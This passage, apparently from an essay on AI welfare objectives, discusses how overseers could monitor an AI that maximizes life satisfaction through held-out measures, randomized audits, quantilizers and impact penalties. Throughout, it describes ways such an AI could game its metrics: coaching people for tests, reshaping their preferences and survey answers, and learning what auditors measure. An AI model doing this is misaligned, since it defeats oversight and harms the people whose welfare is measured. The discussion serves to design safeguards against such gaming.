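In the simple model of satisfaction and agency, most of the damage occurs close to the metric's maximum. No society is near that maximum, so today's harms could be a poor guide to the size of later ones. But the model assumes that satisfaction and agency compete, and they may not always do so. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores more than the ordinary chatbot did, without measurably harming students' exam results.

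Such harms would also be harder to study in the 9.8 society. Bastani and colleagues had classes that practised without AI for comparison, and Budzyń and colleagues had detection rates from before the clinics introduced it. If everyone had relied on an assistant since childhood, researchers would have no unaided group or earlier record to use, unless someone had kept one.

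## What an AI objective should monitor

Deciding what to measure is separate from deciding which measures to maximize. A government can test what people are able to do without AI and keep the results, but never tell an AI to improve them. Someone who doubts that agency is good in itself still has a reason to measure it, because measuring it costs little and doesn't commit anyone to a theory of well-being. Maximizing it is riskier, because an AI will look for the easiest way to raise the number, which may do nothing for anyone's agency.

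### Indicators for particular harms

Anomie, lost skill and boredom have little in common, so one indicator is unlikely to detect all of them. The table pairs each harm someone might suspect in the 9.8 society with an indicator that could detect it.

| Suspected harm | Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anomie | Suicide rate | Suicide is rare and has many causes |
| Lost agency | Share of people who take decisions back from the AI when they can easily do so | People may stay because the AI chooses well |
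| Lost skill | Performance on everyday tasks without AI | Someone has to decide which skills still matter |
| Boredom | Diaries of what people did and how pleasant it was | Constant mild amusement could keep the ratings up |
| Loss of meaning | Ratings of how worthwhile people find the things they do | People may lower their idea of what is worthwhile |
| Suffering of a few | Share of people who rate their lives 4 or below, or their pain 7 or above | The worst off may not answer surveys |
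| Lost political influence | Share of official decisions that change after citizens object | Citizens may stop objecting |

Suicide rates, test results and records of who leaves don't depend on how people use an answer scale. But a country of ten million with a suicide rate of 12 per 100,000 has about 1,200 suicides a year, so a year-to-year change of less than 8% could easily be chance.

Testing what people can do without AI requires tasks they haven't rehearsed. Someone who fails may only be out of practice, so the testers could have the same people do such tasks themselves for a month and then retest them. If most of them don't recover, they had lost a skill rather than a habit, which matters more if the AI ever stops working.

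In existing societies, people leaving something is a useful sign that they are dissatisfied with it. The OECD (2025) notes that job dissatisfaction predicts quitting and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce. But dissatisfied people may keep an AI assistant only because everyone else has one, as many students do with TikTok. A better test would be to let whole towns give up the assistant together for a few months and then see how many people want it back.

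In the OECD's version of a time-use diary, people record each activity and rate it from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). The diary still relies on people's own accounts, but it would show that the man in the earlier example was repeating his evenings even if he rated each one +3.

The OECD's shortest set of questions takes about a minute and covers life satisfaction, how worthwhile people find the things they do, and how much pain they have felt over the past week. The pain question, new in the 2025 guidelines, looks like a good addition because Case and Deaton found that pain was much more closely correlated with suicide than life ratings were. Adding a second overall rating, such as the Cantril ladder, would probably help less. O'Connor mentions evidence that people's wealth and power may affect their answers on the ladder more than their life satisfaction ratings, so the ladder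 might register some loss of influence. But if people came to expect less from life, both ratings would probably rise.

### A headline number or a dashboard

An overseer who followed all these indicators would have a dashboard, a set of measures published side by side. In *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) argue that most dashboards work badly. When some indicators rise and others fall, nobody can say whether life is getting better overall, and politicians can quote whichever ones suit them. Dashboards also mix the conditions for a good life, such as income, with the outcome, and rarely show how much each indicator matters.

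Burger and colleagues propose subjective well-being, usually life satisfaction, as the headline number, with the conditions that support it listed underneath. Kelsey O'Connor and the late Ruut Veenhoven, who disagreed about the Easterlin paradox, were both co-authors. The proposal has clear advantages for a government because one number is easy to communicate and people, rather than experts, judge their own lives.

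They would also use statistical models to estimate how much each condition contributes to satisfaction, and use the estimates as weights. This would be a mistake for anyone worried about harms that satisfaction ratings miss. If people's ratings don't fall when they lose agency, the model will give agency a weight of about zero, and the government will pay least attention to the indicator that could have revealed the loss.

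The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, almost half of them from the UN's existing development goals. The indicators cover peace and human rights, current well-being, inequality, and the resources that future well-being depends on. The group's members couldn't agree on a headline number, so they offered two examples instead. One is household income adjusted for inequality, and the other also lowers the score where health, the environment or other conditions are poor. Either would require judging how much of one good makes up for a lack of another.

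Of the dashboard's 31 indicators, life satisfaction is the only one the group lists under subjective well-being, and none covers boredom, a sense of purpose or whether people direct their own lives. Most of the others, such as clean water and homicide, would look excellent in the 9.8 society. One work indicator, the rate of labour underutilization, counts people who want a job or more hours and don't have them, so it would fall to zero if everybody stopped wanting to work. The share of young people not in education, employment or training would still rise whatever they wanted, so adaptive preferences can't hide a change in it.

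The group designed its list for today's governments, for whom most of the gaps matter less. But it also reports that several indicators appear two to four years late on average, which would be far too slow to oversee an AI that can change people's daily lives within weeks.

The OECD holds that life evaluation, feelings and the sense of living well are each valuable in their own right, and recommends measuring all three. For overseeing an AI, this seems better than using a single headline number. The AI needs one objective to maximize, but its overseers don't have to combine everything they watch into one number. They can notice that satisfaction has risen and skills have fallen without deciding how many points of satisfaction a skill is worth.

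### Weights based on what people want

If the AI is to pursue several goods at once, someone has to weight them. The Human Development Index weights income, health and education equally. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weighting transparent but essentially arbitrary. Experts could choose the weights, or researchers could estimate them from people's preferences.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, developed a way to do the last of these. They treat how well off a person is as depending on many aspects of life, and compiled a long list of aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics. They then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options, each with a different mix of aspects. For small changes, the resulting index works like this:

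change in well-being = *w*₁ × (change in aspect 1) + *w*₂ × (change in aspect 2) + …

Each *w* is the marginal utility of that aspect, the value people place on a little more of it. If someone is indifferent between one more point of life satisfaction and two more points of control over their life, satisfaction has twice the weight of control.

Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom. If people's ratings of their lives already reflected everything they wanted, the other aspects should have added almost nothing to their choices. This is a good reason not to make life satisfaction an AI's whole objective. But the choices were hypothetical, and they don't prove that the other aspects are good for the person choosing, since people may value their family's happiness for their family's sake.

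An AI that maximized the index could still do a lot of damage, because the weights are valid only for small changes. In the two-good society with 50 units each in satisfaction and agency, another unit of either is worth the same. An index of resources with those weights would be *s* + *a*, which is 100 however the society divides its resources. An AI maximizing it could therefore let agency fall to zero, moving those resources to satisfaction, without lowering the index. As agency became scarcer, researchers would have to keep asking people what they wanted, much as the human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model keeps updating the proxy.

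The AI might also change people's survey answers. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. If an AI assistant gradually taught people not to care about control, a new survey would give control a lower weight, and the AI could then take more of it away. Overseers could partly guard against this by keeping the original weights and investigating any large change.

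### Measures kept out of the objective

Machine-learning researchers keep some data out of training and use it to test what a system has learned. A held-out measure applies the same idea to welfare. Overseers track it, but the AI gets no reward for improving it and ideally never receives the results.

If a government adds every indicator that reveals a problem to an AI's objective, it will have no independent indicators left for checking the AI's results. Suppose an AI maximizes satisfaction, and a test shows that people are losing the ability to plan their own lives. If the government adds the test score to the objective, the AI could raise scores by giving people more decisions to make or by coaching them for the test for an hour a year. If coaching is easier, scores will recover while the ability continues to decline, and the government will have lost its only evidence of the decline.

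A simulation illustrates how an AI can satisfy even a broad measure without achieving the measure's purpose. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a welfare metric that multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability, so that a high score on one can't easily make up for a very low score on another. Simulated agents still learned, by trial and error, to score well with heavy automation and little income redistribution, a combination the metric was meant to discourage. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. The simulated economy has only three agents, so the result is more useful as a warning about metrics than as a forecast about real economies.

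*Happiness and Public Choice* (2010), by the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, warns that once a government makes a happiness index an official goal, politicians have a reason to manipulate it and citizens have a reason to answer strategically. For instance, if an AI sent extra help to everyone who rated their life below 4, people who were doing fairly well might start answering 3. Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to inform democratic debate rather than have a government maximize the index.

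Burger and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence that people answer strategically. They add that subjective well-being would be a headline indicator, not the only target of policy, and that governments could aim at the conditions for a good life instead. This is a fair defence of publishing the number. But an AI that maximizes average life satisfaction makes it the target, so the defence doesn't apply to the 9.8 society. Existing surveys also can't show how people would answer if their answers decided what an AI did for them.

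A measure can stop being held out even if nobody adds it to the objective. Suppose a company trains many versions of an AI and releases the first one that passes an audit. If a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 50 harmful versions, there is a 92% chance that at least one will pass. The company has then selected for passing the audit, just as if it had trained the AI to pass. So when a version fails, the company needs to find out why before it tries another, and the next audit should use different tests.

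### An audit after five years

Suppose an AI begins to manage daily life in half the districts of a country of ten million. The government chooses the districts by lottery, and the others wait five years. The AI's objective is average life satisfaction. Auditors independent of its developers interview and test 3,000 people in each half, at the start and again after five years. They also collect suicide statistics for the whole country.

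| | Districts with the AI | Waiting districts | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction (the objective) | 8.2 to 9.1 | 8.2 to 8.3 | +0.8 |
| Passed a test of everyday planning without AI | 80% to 66% | 80% to 78% | −12 points |
| Did something new to them in the past month | 40% to 39% | 40% to 40% | −1 point |
| Suicides per 100,000 people a year | 12 to 9 | 12 to 12 | −3 |

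The last column removes changes that affected the whole country. Without the waiting districts, the auditors would have blamed the AI for a loss of 14 points in planning instead of 12. Chance could account for a difference of about 3 points in the planning test, 4 in new activities and 2 in the suicide rate, or somewhat more if the districts differ a lot. The AI therefore seems to have made people more satisfied and less able to plan, and to have prevented some suicides. It had no detectable effect on new activities.

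The audit can't show whether the loss of planning ability is a harm. Most people have forgotten how to do long division, and few would give up their calculators to get the skill back. But the auditors can show people the results and ask whether they mind, and test whether the ability returns with practice. The government could postpone extending the AI to the other districts until they have done so. It should agree on that rule beforehand, because a 0.8-point gain in satisfaction will make a pause unpopular.

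The comparison ends when the waiting districts get the AI too. To continue it, the government would have to leave some districts out for longer, preferably ones that volunteered, or have districts take turns going without the AI. Adding more held-out measures also makes false alarms more likely, since a few will move by chance. If the AI had no effect on any of 20 independent measures, an audit that used the usual 5% threshold for each would still have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

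### Limiting how hard an AI optimizes

Monitoring can only reveal damage once it has begun. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make an AI optimize less, so that a flaw in its objective does less damage.

The simplest approach is for the AI to stop at a level that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. In the two-good society, an AI that stopped when the metric reached 8 would leave the value of people's lives at 14, within 1% of the maximum. If it continued to 9.8, that value would be only 11.79. But if satisfaction and agency didn't compete for resources, stopping at 8 would deprive people of almost two points of satisfaction for no benefit. An average of 8 could also mean that 80% of people answer 10 and the rest answer 0, so a rule about the worst off would be better than a rule about the average.

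Satisficing also doesn't restrict how the AI reaches its target. It could raise the average to 8 by changing how people use the scale, if that was the first method it found. And an AI that tried to be as certain as possible that it had reached 8 might never stop collecting resources and checking its results.

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that would be fairly safe to choose from at random, such as policies that experienced officials might propose. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If it picks from the top 1%, the expected amount of any kind of harm is at most 100 times what it would be with a random pick from the whole range. So if one action in 100,000 would be disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it. An ordinary maximizer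 would always choose that action if it had the highest expected score.

The quantilizer gives up some performance for safety. If the proposals' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above average, while one from the top 1% is about 2.7 above, so the quantilizer gets roughly 70% of the improvement. The risk also accumulates. A one in 1,000 chance of disaster at each decision becomes about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 decisions.

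Quantilizers offer much weaker protection against diffuse harms, because ordinary policies may already cause a little of them. If the average proposal took 0.001 points' worth of agency from each person, the guarantee would still allow an average loss of 0.1 points per decision, or 2 points after 20 decisions. The officials might also start relying on AI to write their proposals, which would make the range of actions itself less safe.

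A third approach penalizes an AI for reducing what is possible. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner and colleagues gave an agent several goals besides its main one. The agent lost points whenever an action changed how well it could pursue those other goals, compared with doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, this discouraged irreversible side effects, such as pushing a box into a corner.

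This penalty protects the agent's options, which aren't the same as people's. If an AI could still find the woman in the earlier example a new job at any time, it would lose no points when she became unable to find one herself. A penalty that protected her agency would have to measure what she could achieve without the AI's help. Counting her legal options wouldn't be enough, because she is legally free to make her own decisions but no longer knows how. But what people can achieve would be difficult to measure, and once the measure affected the AI's score, the AI would have a reason to exploit its flaws. It might offer people many trivial choices to offset the loss of an important one it had removed.

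Penalizing an AI for reducing people's options can also prevent changes that people want. Marrying, having a child, moving abroad and signing a treaty that bans a weapon all close off some options, so the AI might refuse to help with any of them. The designer could make an exception for options that people give up knowingly, but then someone has to judge whether they understood what they were losing.

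### Proposals and company rules

Few organizations that build AI try to measure its effect on people's lives as a whole. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, by Jonathan Stray, sets out a process for doing so. A company first chooses a well-being metric together with the people its system affects. It then finds a proxy that it can measure quickly and predict, and uses that proxy to judge the team that runs the system. The team can improve its score by adding the proxy to the system's objective or by other means, such as changing the product's design. The company keeps checking whether the metric is still the right one.

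Stray illustrates the process with Facebook, which began changing its news feed in 2017 to promote "meaningful social interactions". Facebook surveyed thousands of people about what they found meaningful, trained a model to predict it and used the predictions to rank posts. The company also accepted a related change to its videos that cut the time people spent on Facebook by an estimated 50 million hours a day. But it never published an evaluation of whether users were better off. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers had found that the new ranking rewarded outrage. A held-out measure of hostility could have revealed this to the public much sooner.

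One strength of the process is that it lets a company monitor a metric without automatically optimizing it. But a team judged on a metric also has a reason to game it, so the company would need other measures that the team isn't responsible for. Stray accepts that any measure used as a target may become unreliable and need replacing.

IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes how to assess an AI system's effects on well-being. Developers identify who the system affects, choose indicators from areas such as health, work and community, collect data before and after release, and use the results to improve the system. These indicators cover much more than engagement or user ratings. But the standard doesn't specify how much harm is too much, and a developer can choose indicators on which its product is likely to do well. Van der Maden and colleagues report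 that researchers still don't know whether the available frameworks are sufficient or what would happen if AI systems optimized for well-being.

Ruan and colleagues' framework divides flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary dimensions, each with its own safeguards. It combines surveys with records of behaviour and official statistics. They want flourishing to be both a test of success and a "governing objective function" for AI, although they warn that their framework isn't ready to be an AI's reward. They also hope that a decline in flourishing will give early warning of misaligned AI. The same indicators can't reliably serve as both objective and warning, since an AI that maximizes them will keep them from declining even if it is misaligned.

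A minimum level for each dimension would limit the damage, but how much depends on where the minimum is set. In the two-good society, an AI maximizing satisfaction would reduce agency to the lowest level the rule allows. Value would be 14 if that minimum were 36 units and 11.8 if it were 4.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should not serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get help that improves them. This standard resembles the informed-desire theory of well-being, and it has the same difficulty with people who would endorse almost complete dependence.

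In its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter users or encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about how long they stay. It also tracks whether they come back, which could mean that ChatGPT was useful or that they have become dependent on it. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

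These rules are better than maximizing thumbs-up ratings, and tests for reliance and flattery can work as held-out measures if the companies don't also train on them. But the rules and tests mostly concern what a model does in one conversation. A thousand conversations could each follow the rules and together leave someone unable to manage alone. Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec specifies how much skill users would have to lose before the company changed its product, and outsiders can't check for such a loss without access to the users.

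### Paternalism, who chooses and gaming

Someone who likes her AI assistant could reasonably object to the government testing whether she can live without it. Her objection is much stronger against acting on the results than against collecting them. A voluntary test takes nothing from her, and she may want to know the answer. If officials took the assistant away because she failed, they would be overruling her about her own life, as people have often done to disabled people who said they were content. Publishing the results, keeping it easy to stop using the assistant, and offering practice at living without it to anyone who wants it would address much of the harm without overruling anyone.

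Children are a harder case because a child who grows up with an assistant can't give informed consent to never learning how to make decisions. But societies already require children to learn to read, because only adults who can read get to choose whether to do it. Officials could use the same argument for teaching children to run their own lives.

Choosing the measures is also a political decision. Stray thinks the people affected should take part, but admits that nobody knows how a platform would ask a billion users what to optimize. *STELA* describes a four-stage process for doing this on a smaller scale, in which researchers drew up rules for AI with members of particular communities and compared those rules with developers' rules. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP warns that the results of public consultation depend on how organizers frame the questions and who they hear from.

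When a society chooses its measures may matter as much as how it chooses them. People who have relied on an AI for decades may no longer think to measure what they have lost, and the AI may have influenced what they care about. A society could choose its first measures before it hands over much control, and make it easier to add a measure than to drop one. This would give the first generation more influence than later ones, so later generations should still be able to drop a measure, perhaps by a large majority after a public debate.

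Even well-chosen measures would be open to gaming. Officials can misclassify suicides, companies can coach users for tests, and an AI that reads the news can learn what the auditors measure. Keeping the measures secret would make gaming harder, but citizens couldn't then check whether the measures were any good. Exam boards handle a similar conflict by publishing the syllabus in advance and the questions afterwards. Auditors could likewise announce that they will test planning, but not publish this year's tasks until everyone has taken the test. An AI trying to raise the scores would then have to prepare people for any planning task that might come up, which is much closer to teaching them to plan.
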